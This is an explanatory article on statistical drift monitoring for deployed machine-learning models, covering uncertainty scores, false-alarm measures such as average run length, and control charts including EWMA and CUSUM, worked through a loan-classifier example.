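# Turning per-input uncertainty scores into sequential monitoring alarms

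## What does an alarm built on uncertainty scores watch for?

Many machine-learning models produce an uncertainty score with each answer, a number that estimates how uncertain the answer is. A monitor records these scores while the model is in service, compares them with the scores from when its developers validated it, and raises an alarm when the two sets stop matching. The main advantage of this method is that it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Much of the statistics behind it comes from industrial quality control, where a factory measures a stream of parts to detect when a machine has slipped out of adjustment.

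A lender might use a classifier to sort loan applicants into likely repayers and likely defaulters. While the classifier was performing as validated, its confidence in the class it chose averaged 0.91. One day the average is 0.89. The lender can't yet check whether the classifier did worse that day, because most borrowers who default take months to do so.

Outcomes often arrive late, as they do with loans. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the examples of fraud, which a bank confirms only after a dispute resolves, and diagnoses that wait for laboratory results. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the gap between decision and outcome the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud and can run to years in clinical prediction. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how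 such delays affect a detector that uses correct answers. The detector alarms when precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, drops more than 5% from its starting level. It fired shortly after the damage began when answers were instant, but with the delays of months to years that are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never fired before the simulation ended. Monitors that needed no answers also gave no reliable signal while precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

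A single low score is useful for deciding what to do with the input that received it. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) describes selective classification, in which the model gives its prediction when the score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *$TCP_\alpha$*, trained a confidence score for a model that identifies ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music. Rejecting the least confident 8% of predictions raised the model's macro-F1, an accuracy measure averaged over classes, from 0.89 to 0.98.

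But low scores also turn up when nothing is wrong. If 5% of the lender's applications normally score below 0.65, then 400 applications a day will produce about 20 such scores, and a twenty-first is unremarkable. Ackerman, Barash and colleagues (2022), in *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems*, point out that a fault in a learned model usually shows only in its aggregate behaviour over many examples. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, trained classifiers on handwritten digits with one digit left out, then fed in the missing digit. The confidences before and after overlapped heavily, so a single score could reveal little, and the model was sometimes more confident than usual on the unseen digit even though it was wrong.

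The average is much steadier than the individual scores. Suppose that in normal operation the lender's confidences scatter around 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.12. The mean of 400 independent applications then has a standard error of $0.12/\sqrt{400} = 0.006$, so a fall of 0.02 is more than three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce on any given day. A small lender with 40 applications a day has a standard error of 0.019, and for that lender a day at 0.89 is unremarkable. (If applications arrive in clusters, say from one employer that has just laid people off, they are not independent and both standard errors are too small.)

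### The scores

A classifier typically produces raw outputs called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose the lender's model uses three classes (repays on time, repays late, defaults) and gives one application the probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

The **maximum probability** is the model's confidence in the class it picks:

$$s_{\max}(x) = \max_c \, p_c(x) = 0.70.$$

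The maximum softmax probability is the standard baseline in this field. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed it and also warned that, on its own, it is a misleading guide to confidence.

**Entropy** measures how far the probability spreads over all $K$ classes. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) divides it by $\log K$, so that 0 means certainty and 1 means an even split:

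$$H(x) = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \log p_j}{\log K} = \frac{0.80}{1.10} \approx 0.73.$$

The **margin** is the gap between the two most probable classes, here $0.70 - 0.20 = 0.50$.

With two classes, these three scores rank every input identically, since the margin is $2s_{\max} - 1$ and entropy falls steadily as $s_{\max}$ rises. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ. An application with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 has the same maximum as before. Its margin is smaller, at 0.41, which suggests more doubt, but its entropy is also smaller, at about 0.65, which suggests less. Even with two classes, the scores' daily averages can move differently. Because entropy is a curved function of confidence, its mean can change when mean confidence doesn't.

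An **out-of-distribution score** measures how unlike the training data an input looks. A common version, which *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes, works on the features $h(x)$ that the network computes just before its final layer. It takes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, then finds the Mahalanobis distance (distance measured in units of the data's own spread) to the nearest class centre:

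$$d(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)}.$$

With two uncorrelated features whose standard deviations are 1 and 2, and class centres at (0, 0) and (6, 0), an input at (2, 4) lies $\sqrt{4+4} \approx 2.8$ from the first centre and $\sqrt{16+4} \approx 4.5$ from the second. Its score is the distance to the nearest centre, 2.8. The energy score instead uses the logits directly and, at its usual temperature of 1, is $E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$. Logits of (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give the same softmax probabilities but energies of about −2.4 and −12.4, because the energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

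No single uncertainty score is best in every setting. In the benchmark by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, simple probability scores were best at catching ordinary misclassifications. For convolutional image networks given unfamiliar images, margin-based scores did best when the images were close to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images grew less similar to it. The choice of score therefore partly determines which changes the alarm can catch.

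A model's probabilities are *calibrated* when they match observed frequencies. For example, a calibrated model is right about 90% of the time on inputs where its confidence is 0.9. The calibration set is data from normal operation, set aside to estimate the baseline (the distribution of scores while the model works as validated) and to set the alarm threshold. Despite its name, the set can serve these purposes even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the monitor only compares new scores with the baseline.

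### What can change

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct answer. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

Drift is any lasting departure of this distribution from the baseline period, and it takes three main forms, depending on which factor changes. In covariate shift, the inputs $p(x)$ change but the relation $p(y \mid x)$ holds, as when an advertising campaign brings the lender younger applicants with short credit histories. In label shift, the class mix $p(y)$ changes but the inputs within each class do not, as when a recession raises the share of defaulters but defaulters look the same on paper as before. In the third form, the relation $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes, as when rents go up and applicants with the same paperwork as last year's default more often. This form is usually called concept drift, although the quality-assurance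 book by Ackerman and colleagues notes that practitioners disagree about the terms.

Real shifts combine these kinds of change. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where an epidemic changes how common a disease is while mutations and partly effective drugs change its symptoms.

The third form is hard to detect without correct answers because each score is computed from $x$ alone. If $p(x)$ does not change, the distribution of the scores cannot change either, whatever has happened to the answers, and no statistic computed from those scores will help. Solozobov tested a combination of label-free indicators on a public data set of about 590,000 card transactions. The combination detected every injected change in the inputs, including those mixed with concept drift, but missed concept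 drift that left the features unchanged. This limit is especially serious for fraud detection, since criminals have a strong incentive to make their transactions look normal. In the lender's case, the average of 0.89 may come from new applicants, a new class mix or chance, but the rent increase on its own would have left it at 0.91.

Drift can also be abrupt or gradual. Abrupt drift reaches its full size at one moment, the change point, as when a software update starts sending monthly income in a field that used to hold annual income. Gradual drift grows over many inputs, as when an economy slides into recession. Ackerman and colleagues tested both in their digit experiment. Each stream held 2,000 confidence scores, with the change starting after the first 1,000. In the most abrupt version, every later image showed the unseen digit, while in the slowest, that digit's share rose by five percentage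 points every 60 images. The most abrupt version was among the quickest to detect, and the gradual ones took longer.

### From a stream of scores to an alarm

The monitoring procedure has four steps: compute a score for each input, aggregate the scores over time, compare the aggregate with the baseline, and raise an alarm if the difference crosses a threshold. For the lender, the score is the maximum probability, the aggregate is the daily mean, and the baseline is 0.91. The lender might set the alarm to go off when the daily mean drops below 0.892, which is three standard errors under the baseline.

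*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a fuller version for classifiers that score each text by its probability of being unsafe. The monitor collects recent scores in a window and compares them with a stored reference using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. The reference stays frozen once monitoring begins, which the paper treats as critical to the validity of its tests. In the main experiments, the reference holds only the first 100 or 200 scores of the stream. With 100 scores, the lender's estimate of its baseline mean would have a standard error of 0.012, over half the drop it is trying to judge.

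Comparing whole distributions of scores takes more data than comparing means, but it can detect changes that leave the mean the same. If an unfamiliar group of inputs makes the model overconfident on some and uncertain on others, the two effects can cancel in the average and still widen the distribution.

### False alarms, benign alarms and delay

Papers use "false alarm" in two senses. In the strict sense, an alarm is false if the monitored scores have not departed from the baseline and only sampling noise set it off. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, applies this sense to input features instead of scores. He simulates 30 days without drift and counts every alarm as false. The population stability index, a popular industry measure, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had only 50 records. The usual measure of how often such alarms occur is the average run length,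 the expected number of observations before one occurs.

A benign alarm responds to a real change that does not reduce the model's performance. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, created a pure case in two chest X-ray classifiers by shifting the networks' internal features only in directions that do not affect the final layer's output. Every output stayed the same to about thirteen decimal places. A monitor on the features detected all six of these interventions, while a monitor on the logits detected none. The feature monitor made no statistical error, since the features had moved, but the change did not matter to the diagnosis.

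Many authors would count those six as false alarms all the same. Podkopaev and Ramdas do so explicitly. Their null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\; R_T(f) \le R_S(f) + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $R_S$ and $R_T$ are the model's expected loss on the original and the new data and $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase that the user will tolerate. Any alarm while $H_0$ holds is false, however much the data have changed. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) likewise aims its alarm at harmful shift only, with estimated errors in place of observed ones. Some papers use both senses. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, report "benign-shift false alarms" in their abstract, then prove a limit on the false-alarm rate that applies only when the data have not shifted at all.

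A guarantee that limits alarms when the error has not risen also limits alarms when nothing has changed, since without a change the error cannot have risen. A monitor that only limits alarms when nothing has changed, say to 5%, may still go off at every benign change, and *Failing Loudly* (2018) observes that in practice distributions shift constantly and often harmlessly. The first guarantee is harder to keep, however, because it requires either correct answers or a trustworthy estimate of the errors. Whether falling confidence can serve as that estimate is a separate question.

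Detection delay is the number of observations between the start of a change and the alarm. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate it with a simulated stream whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, far too little to see in a plot. A running sum of the evidence crossed its threshold of 2 60 observations after the change, which is two months for a process measured daily and one second for a sensor that reports 60 times a second. A threshold of 1 would have detected this kind of shift much sooner, but in the same run it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

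## Why do repeated checks raise false alarms, and how is their rate measured?

A statistical test at the 5% level, run once on data that have not changed, has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. A monitor runs its test repeatedly, and each run is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose the lender replaced its threshold of 0.892 with a 5% test on each day's mean confidence. Even if the data never changed, the test would raise an alarm on about 18 days a year, and the chance of a year without a false alarm would be $0.95^{365}$, less than one in a hundred million.

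Even a few checks can raise the chance of a false alarm well above the 5% level of a single test. *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers* (Ackerman, Dube and Farchi, 2020) splits 100 observations into five separate windows of 20 and considers a 5% test on each. If nothing has changed and the windows are independent, the probability that none of the five tests raises an alarm is $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. For $w$ independent windows and a test at level $\alpha$, that chance is $1-(1-\alpha)^w$.

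Many monitors check far more often than that, because waiting for each window to fill delays the alarm. Ackerman and colleagues simulated the effect of checking after every new value. They drew 10,000 streams of 100 values from a normal distribution with mean 0. From the 20th value on, they tested after each new value whether the mean differed from 0, using a t-test on all the values so far, for a total of 81 tests per stream. The true mean stayed at 0 throughout, but at the 5% level about 23% of the streams had at least one rejection.

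The match with the five-window figure is a coincidence. If the 81 tests had been independent, 98% of the streams would have had a rejection. But neighbouring tests share nearly all their data, so they tend to raise false alarms together. The streams averaged 4.08 rejections each, close to the $81 \times 0.05 = 4.05$ expected with or without overlap, but all of these fell in 23% of the streams, about 18 per affected stream. So a false alarm from overlapping tests tends to persist, and waiting for several rejections before declaring drift, as an earlier detector by Dube and Farchi did, protects less than it seems to. Stopping at 100 values also limited the share of streams with a false alarm. On an endless stream, a test of this kind with a fixed threshold is certain to reject eventually.

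Off-the-shelf drift detectors can do much worse. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) ran seven detectors from river, a Python library for streaming data, on 10,000 streams that each began with 2,500 observations before any change. With the library's default settings, ADWIN raised a false alarm on 0.9% of the streams and DDM on 9.2%. KSWIN, which reruns a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a sliding window, did so on 97.1%, and Page-Hinkley on 99.6%. These detectors monitored prediction errors, which can't be computed without the correct answers, and tuning would surely have helped the worst of them. But an untuned detector can have almost any false alarm rate, and even ADWIN's 0.9% applies only to a stretch of 2,500 observations.

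### Three measures of the false alarm rate

Let $T$ be the number of observations up to the first alarm, and let the subscript $\infty$ mean that the stream never changes. The average run length is then

$$\mathrm{ARL} = \mathbb{E}_\infty[T].$$

For example, a chart might raise an alarm whenever a value lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the values are independent and normally distributed, each has a 0.27% chance of triggering an alarm, so the average run length (ARL) is $1/0.0027 \approx 370$ values.

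An ARL guarantees a long wait before a false alarm only on average, and many individual waits are much shorter. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) describes a monitor of blood potassium in heart attack patients. At an ARL of 180 measurements, the chance of a false alarm within the first 60 is $1-e^{-60/180} \approx 28\%$. Reducing that chance to 5% takes an ARL of about 1,200. In the patient records, the alarm went off within 60 measurements for 39% of survivors at the lower ARL and 23% at the higher one, higher than the calculated 28% and 5%. The paper concludes that survivors' potassium levels really do change, though less than those of patients who die, so the extra alarms would reflect real but benign changes. A formula that fits real measurements badly could also explain the difference.

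The conversion from ARL to probability assumes that run lengths follow an exponential distribution. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that they approximately do for some standard methods when the threshold is high, and the ARL then describes the false alarms completely. In other cases, a high ARL can be misleading because early false alarms may still be common. For example, a monitor that raises its first false alarm at observation 100 half of the time and at observation 19,900 the other half has an ARL of 10,000.

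Real monitors have milder versions of this problem. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2022), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, explain that a detector with overlapping windows of size $W$ usually can't raise an alarm until its first window fills. It is then unusually prone to false alarms until about observation $2W$, and less prone afterwards. Errors in the baseline have a similar effect. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) examines a chart for a process's variance whose limits allow a 25% chance of a false alarm within 1,000 samples. When the true variance is known, the ARL is about 3,450. When the variance is estimated from a calibration sample, the ARL can rise to about 6,800, because a few charts get limits so loose that they run for a very long time. Even so, very early false alarms become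 more likely as the calibration sample gets smaller.

Some methods limit the chance of an early false alarm as well as the average run length (ARL). For the ARL-controlling detectors in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026), the chance of a false alarm by observation $m$ is at most $m/A$, where $A$ is the guaranteed ARL. With $A = 10{,}000$, at most 10% of unchanged streams have an alarm in the first 1,000 observations. The monitor with false alarms split evenly between observations 100 and 19,900 could not meet this guarantee, because half of its unchanged streams have an alarm by observation 100.

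The lifetime false alarm probability is a much stricter measure:

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(T < \infty) \le \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, at least 95% of monitors on unchanged streams never raise an alarm, however long they run. No monitor with a finite ARL can offer this, because a lifetime false-alarm probability below one makes the ARL infinite, as Halme and Koivunen (2026) note in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*. Farran's own monitor, one of the methods that limit the lifetime probability, aims for 5% and raised a false alarm on 3.8% of the unchanged stretches.

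Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5% makes late changes slower to detect, because the 5% must be divided over all future time and later periods get smaller shares. If each year gets half of what remains, the first year gets 2.5% and the tenth only about 0.005%, so a change in the tenth year must produce far stronger evidence to set off an alarm. Shares that shrink more slowly reduce the delay. With the schedule that Saha and Ramdas use, the extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. However, their monitor isn't told in advance what normal data look like, so the data after a change could be another stream's normal data. Since the monitor must never raise an alarm on most normal streams, it has some chance of never detecting the change, which makes its expected delay infinite. Saha and Ramdas therefore give limits on the delay that hold with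 high probability instead of on average.

A constant conditional false alarm rate fixes the risk at each step, given that no alarm has occurred so far:

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(T = t \mid T \ge t) = \alpha \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Run lengths then follow a geometric distribution, which is the discrete counterpart of the exponential, and the ARL is $1/\alpha$. The monitor is memoryless. After 9,000 quiet observations, the expected wait for a false alarm is the same as it was at the start, so an alarm on the third day is as surprising as one on the three-hundredth. But a constant rate puts no limit on the total, and an ARL of 10,000 does not make the first 10,000 observations safe. The chance of a false alarm among them is

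$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

Three monitors show how far the measures can disagree:

| Monitor on an unchanged stream | ARL | False alarm within 1,000 observations | Within 10,000 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | certain |
| Alarm at 100 or 19,900, with equal chance | 10,000 | 50% | 50% | certain |
| Lifetime probability of 5% | infinite | at most 5% | at most 5% | at most 5% |

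A constant false alarm rate requires a threshold that changes over time, at least early on. Cobb and colleagues tested such a scheme on tissue scans with a target ARL of 5,000. Over 15,000 runs without a change, the average run length was 4,949, and the run lengths closely followed the geometric distribution. When the scans started coming from a new hospital, the scheme took an average of 53 observations to raise an alarm.

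Ackerman and colleagues compared a constant-rate method with a simple rerun test on 15 streams of image batches in which one kind of image gradually replaced another. They tried two measures of how far each batch lay from the training images. With these measures, the rerun test had average delays of 14 and 13 batches, against 20 and 18 for the constant-rate method, but on average 9% and 32% of its alarms were false. The constant-rate method raised no false alarms, but each stream had only 59 normal batches, too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The constant-rate method also searched the whole history instead of a window, so its thresholds may not explain all of the difference.

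### Volume and many monitors

An ARL is measured in observations, so the number of false alarms per day depends on how fast observations arrive. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives an ARL of 465 for a common setting of CUSUM, a chart that adds up deviations from the baseline. If a service that handles a million inputs a day applied this chart to each input and restarted it after every alarm, it would get about $1{,}000{,}000/465 \approx 2{,}150$ false alarms a day. The lender, with 400 applications a day, would get nearly one a day. If the lender charted its daily means instead, it would get one about every 15 months on average.

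To have only one false alarm a month, the large service needs an ARL of 30 million. That is less costly than it sounds. According to Halme and Koivunen, when the ARL is large, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

$$\frac{\log(\mathrm{ARL})}{I},$$

where $I$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one observation helps to tell the new distribution from the old. For normally distributed scores whose mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, $I = 0.005$. The delay is then about 1,230 inputs at an ARL of 465 and 3,440 at 30 million. At a million inputs a day, 3,440 inputs arrive in five minutes. (This assumes independent scores and a monitor that knows both distributions, so a real one will be slower.) A busy service can therefore afford an enormous ARL, while the lender would wait more than eight days for the same 3,440 applications.

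Running several monitors at once multiplies the number of false alarms. Fifty services like the large one, each with its own chart at an ARL of 465, would together produce about 107,500 false alarms a day. The lender's threshold of three standard errors below the baseline gives one false alarm in about two years if the daily means are normally distributed. If the lender opened 50 branches with the same volume, each with its own monitor, it would get a false alarm about every 15 days.

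These totals hold even if the monitors are not independent, but dependence can make false alarms coincide. With only two classes, confidence, margin and entropy rank every application identically, so monitors on all three would tend to raise false alarms on the same days, and three simultaneous alarms would be little more convincing than one.

Someone who looks after many monitors may care less about the number of false alarms than about the share of alarms that are false. The expected value of this share is called the false discovery rate. Halme and Koivunen point out that setting an ARL for each stream roughly controls the number but not the share. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that any system with a finite ARL has a worst-case false discovery rate of one. If no stream ever changes and the user waits for the first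 alarm, an alarm will eventually occur, and it will be false. Raising the ARL from 100 to 10,000 lengthens the wait but doesn't lower the worst-case rate.

A proposed compromise, "error over patience", divides the error rate by the expected monitoring time. A user who accepts a false discovery rate of 5% over an expected 1,000 observations needs a ratio of at most $0.05/1{,}000 = 0.00005$. Any system that meets this limit also has an ARL of at least 20,000 when no stream changes. At a fixed ratio, the permitted error grows with the expected monitoring time, so a user who plans to monitor for ten times as long needs a ratio ten times smaller to keep the same 5% rate.

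### When most alarms are false

Even with a single monitor, a user can't judge whether to believe an alarm from the false alarm rate alone. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a detector that reports five changes in 500 observations. If the detector raises a false alarm every 100 observations on average, an unchanged stream would produce five alarms on average. If it raises one only every 5,000, the expected number falls to 0.1, and five alarms would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

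How often the data really change matters just as much. Suppose that a real change occurs once every $D$ observations on average and that the monitor catches each one with a single alarm. For every real change there are then about $D/\mathrm{ARL}$ false alarms, so the share of alarms that are false is about

$$\frac{D}{D+\mathrm{ARL}}.$$

With a real change every 10,000 observations and an ARL of 100, the monitor raises 100 false alarms for each true one, so 99% of its alarms are false. An ARL of 5,000 still produces two false alarms for each true one. To keep the false share below 10%, the ARL must exceed 90,000, which is nine times the typical interval between real changes. The false share is higher if the monitor misses some of those changes. Ackerman and colleagues warn that an ARL of 100 may be inadequate when each alarm leads to costly work such as retraining the model. In this example,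 the lender would retrain the model 100 times unnecessarily for each real change.

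## How do control charts and CUSUM add up small changes in the scores?

The lender's alarm goes off when a day's mean confidence falls below 0.892, three standard errors under the baseline. If drift lowers the true mean by only one standard error, to 0.904, each day has about a 2.3% chance of crossing the threshold, so the alarm takes 44 days on average. The evidence is strong well before then, but the lender's rule uses only one day's data. The mean over all 44 days would be more than six of its own standard errors below the baseline.

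Control charts can use the earlier days as well. A control chart plots a statistic over time together with limits, and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses one of them. The formulas are simplest for standardised scores,

$$z_t = \frac{x_t - \mu_0}{\sigma_0},$$

where $x_t$ is the charted quantity at time $t$, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are its baseline mean and standard deviation. For a monitor that charts daily means, $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of the daily means, not of individual scores.

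### The Shewhart chart, EWMA and CUSUM

The Shewhart chart, one of the earliest control charts, raises an alarm whenever $|z_t| > 3$. (The lender's threshold is the lower half of this rule.) Each decision depends only on the current value, which suits large, sudden changes. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, at a given false alarm rate, a Shewhart chart maximises the chance of raising the alarm at the observation where the change happens. To catch smaller shifts, factories often add "runs rules", such as an alarm when two of three successive points lie more than two standard deviations out. *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) points out that every added rule shortens the ARL.

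The EWMA, or exponentially weighted moving average, mixes each new score with the previous average:

$$E_t = \lambda z_t + (1-\lambda)E_{t-1}, \qquad E_0 = 0.$$

A score that is $j$ steps old has weight $\lambda(1-\lambda)^j$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, today's score counts for 20%, yesterday's for 16%, and one from ten days ago for about 2%. A smaller $\lambda$ spreads the weight over more past scores, and $\lambda = 1$ makes the EWMA a Shewhart chart. Averaging also reduces the noise. If the scores are independent, the standard deviation of $E_t$ settles at $\sqrt{\lambda/(2-\lambda)}$, which is one third for $\lambda = 0.2$, so the limits can be much tighter. A table in *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (Conover, Tercero-Gómez and Cordero-Franco, 2019) gives limits of ±0.987 for this $\lambda$ and an ARL of 500.

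CUSUM, which Ewan Page introduced in 1954, keeps two running sums, one for increases and one for decreases:

$$C_t^+ = \max(0,\; C_{t-1}^+ + z_t - k), \qquad C_t^- = \max(0,\; C_{t-1}^- - z_t - k).$$

Both sums start at zero, and the alarm goes off when either exceeds the limit $h$. The allowance $k$ is the amount by which a score must deviate before it adds anything. Before a shift, a typical score deviates by less than $k$, so the sums keep dropping back to zero. After a shift larger than $k$, one of them climbs. Each sum depends only on the scores since it was last at zero, so CUSUM's memory has no fixed length.

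### A worked example

Suppose the lender charts daily mean entropy, with a baseline mean of 0.350 and a standard deviation of 0.010, and drift starts on day 4. The table uses $k = 0.5$ for CUSUM and $\lambda = 0.2$ for the EWMA.

| Day | Mean entropy | $z_t$ | $C_t^+$ | $C_t^-$ | $E_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.361 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.341 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
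| 4 | 0.366 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.358 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.371 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.362 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.349 | −0.1 | 3.1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.370 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.369 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.13 |

On day 1 the upper sum is $0 + 1.1 - 0.5 = 0.6$. On day 2 it would be $0.6 - 0.9 - 0.5 = -0.8$, so it resets to zero. From day 4 it mostly rises, and the ordinary value on day 8 lowers it by only 0.6. On day 10 it reaches $4.6 + 1.9 - 0.5 = 6.0$ and passes the limit of $h = 5$. The EWMA crosses its limit of 0.987 on the same day. A three-sigma Shewhart chart never raises an alarm, because the largest single deviation is 2.1.

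The upper sum was last at zero on day 3, which suggests that the change began on day 4. The same sum that triggers a CUSUM alarm therefore also gives a rough estimate of the change point.

### Run lengths

In *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP, a three-sigma chart averages 370 observations between false alarms and takes an average of 44 to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ averages 465 observations between false alarms and detects the same shift in 10.4, about four times as fast.

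These figures are easy to check. A one-standard-deviation shift leaves the nearer three-sigma limit two standard deviations away, and a normal variable exceeds that about once in 44 draws. For CUSUM there is an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses to choose a chart's settings. For one of the two sums,

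$$\mathrm{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166,$$

where $\Delta$ is the average amount that each observation adds before any reset. With no shift, $\Delta = -0.5$ and the formula gives 938. Two sums running side by side raise false alarms twice as often, so the ARL of the whole chart is about 469. With a shift of one standard deviation, $\Delta = 0.5$ for the upper sum and the result is 10.3. Both numbers are close to the published ones.

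The doubling is easy to overlook. Conover and colleagues print a table of CUSUM limits in which $k = 0.5$ needs a limit of 4.095 for an ARL of 370, and they describe this as an upper and lower limit that matches the two-sided three-sigma chart. By Siegmund's formula, though, 4.095 gives an ARL of about 370 for a single sum. Anyone who applies it to both sums will get a false alarm about every 185 observations. (The EWMA limits in the same work are two-sided, as stated.)

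The next table compares the average number of observations before each chart raises an alarm, for shifts of several sizes measured in standard deviations. The Shewhart values follow from the normal distribution, and the CUSUM values from Siegmund's approximation. The EWMA values, for $\lambda = 0.152$, come from Knoth, Woodall and Tercero-Gómez (2021), *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts*.

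| Shift | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM ($k = 0.5$, $h = 5$) | EWMA ($\lambda = 0.152$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 469 | 500 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 140 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 35 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.3 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

The EWMA looks best partly because of how the comparison is set up. Its limits widen over the first observations, and the figures assume that the shift is present from the start, when the limits are narrowest. The advantage of memory disappears for very large shifts. For a shift of four standard deviations, a three-sigma chart has an 84% chance of raising the alarm on the first observation, while this CUSUM usually needs two.

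### The Page-Hinkley test

Software for detecting drift often offers a "Page-Hinkley test". According to Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, it is Page's CUSUM under another name. David Hinkley studied the method in 1971, and the drift literature adopted both names while quality control kept citing only Page. The Page-Hinkley version adds up all the deviations without resetting and subtracts the lowest total so far:

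$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}(x_i - \mu_0 - K), \qquad U_t = S_t - \min_{0 \le i \le t} S_i.$$

In the entropy example, the total in standardised units falls to −1.1 on day 3 and reaches 4.9 on day 10. The difference is 6.0, the same as $C_{10}^+$. The two forms agree at every step as long as the minimum includes the starting total of zero, as in the definition in *Practical Properties of the CUSUM Process* (Baron and Malov, 2025).

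Quality engineers fix $\mu_0$ in advance, from a target or a calibration sample, but Franck and colleagues found that drift researchers most often use the average of all observations so far, including the current one. That average moves towards the new level after a change, so the deviations shrink. If a shift of one standard deviation comes after only 20 observations, then with $k = 0.5$ the expected gain in the sum peaks at about 3.6 and then declines, so the sum may never reach a limit of 5. With 200 earlier observations, the peak would be more than ten times as high. The average has even more time to adapt when the drift is slow.

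The other difference is that quality engineers set $K$ and $H$ in units of the standard deviation, as $K = k\sigma_0$ and $H = h\sigma_0$, which ties both settings to a known ARL if the data are normal. Franck and colleagues found little to no discussion of the data's variability in the drift literature. A fixed $K$ and $H$ can be strict for one stream and loose for another, so no default setting will suit every stream. In Farran's tests, such default settings gave the Page-Hinkley test a very high false alarm rate.

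### Where the sum comes from

CUSUM began as a heuristic, but it follows from a likelihood argument. Let $f_0$ be the density of the scores before the change and $f_1$ the density afterwards. The log-likelihood ratio of one score,

$$\ell(x) = \log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

is positive if the score is more probable under $f_1$ and negative if it is more probable under $f_0$. Its average is negative before the change and positive after it. If the change had happened at a known time $s$, the evidence for it at time $t$ would be the sum of $\ell(x_i)$ from $s$ to $t$. Since $s$ is unknown, CUSUM takes the largest of these sums over all possible starting times, and a simple recursion computes it:

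$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ell(x_t)).$$

The reset to zero discards any starting time for which the evidence has become negative.

For standardised normal scores whose mean moves from 0 to $\delta$, the ratio is

$$\ell(z) = \delta z - \frac{\delta^2}{2} = \delta\left(z - \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

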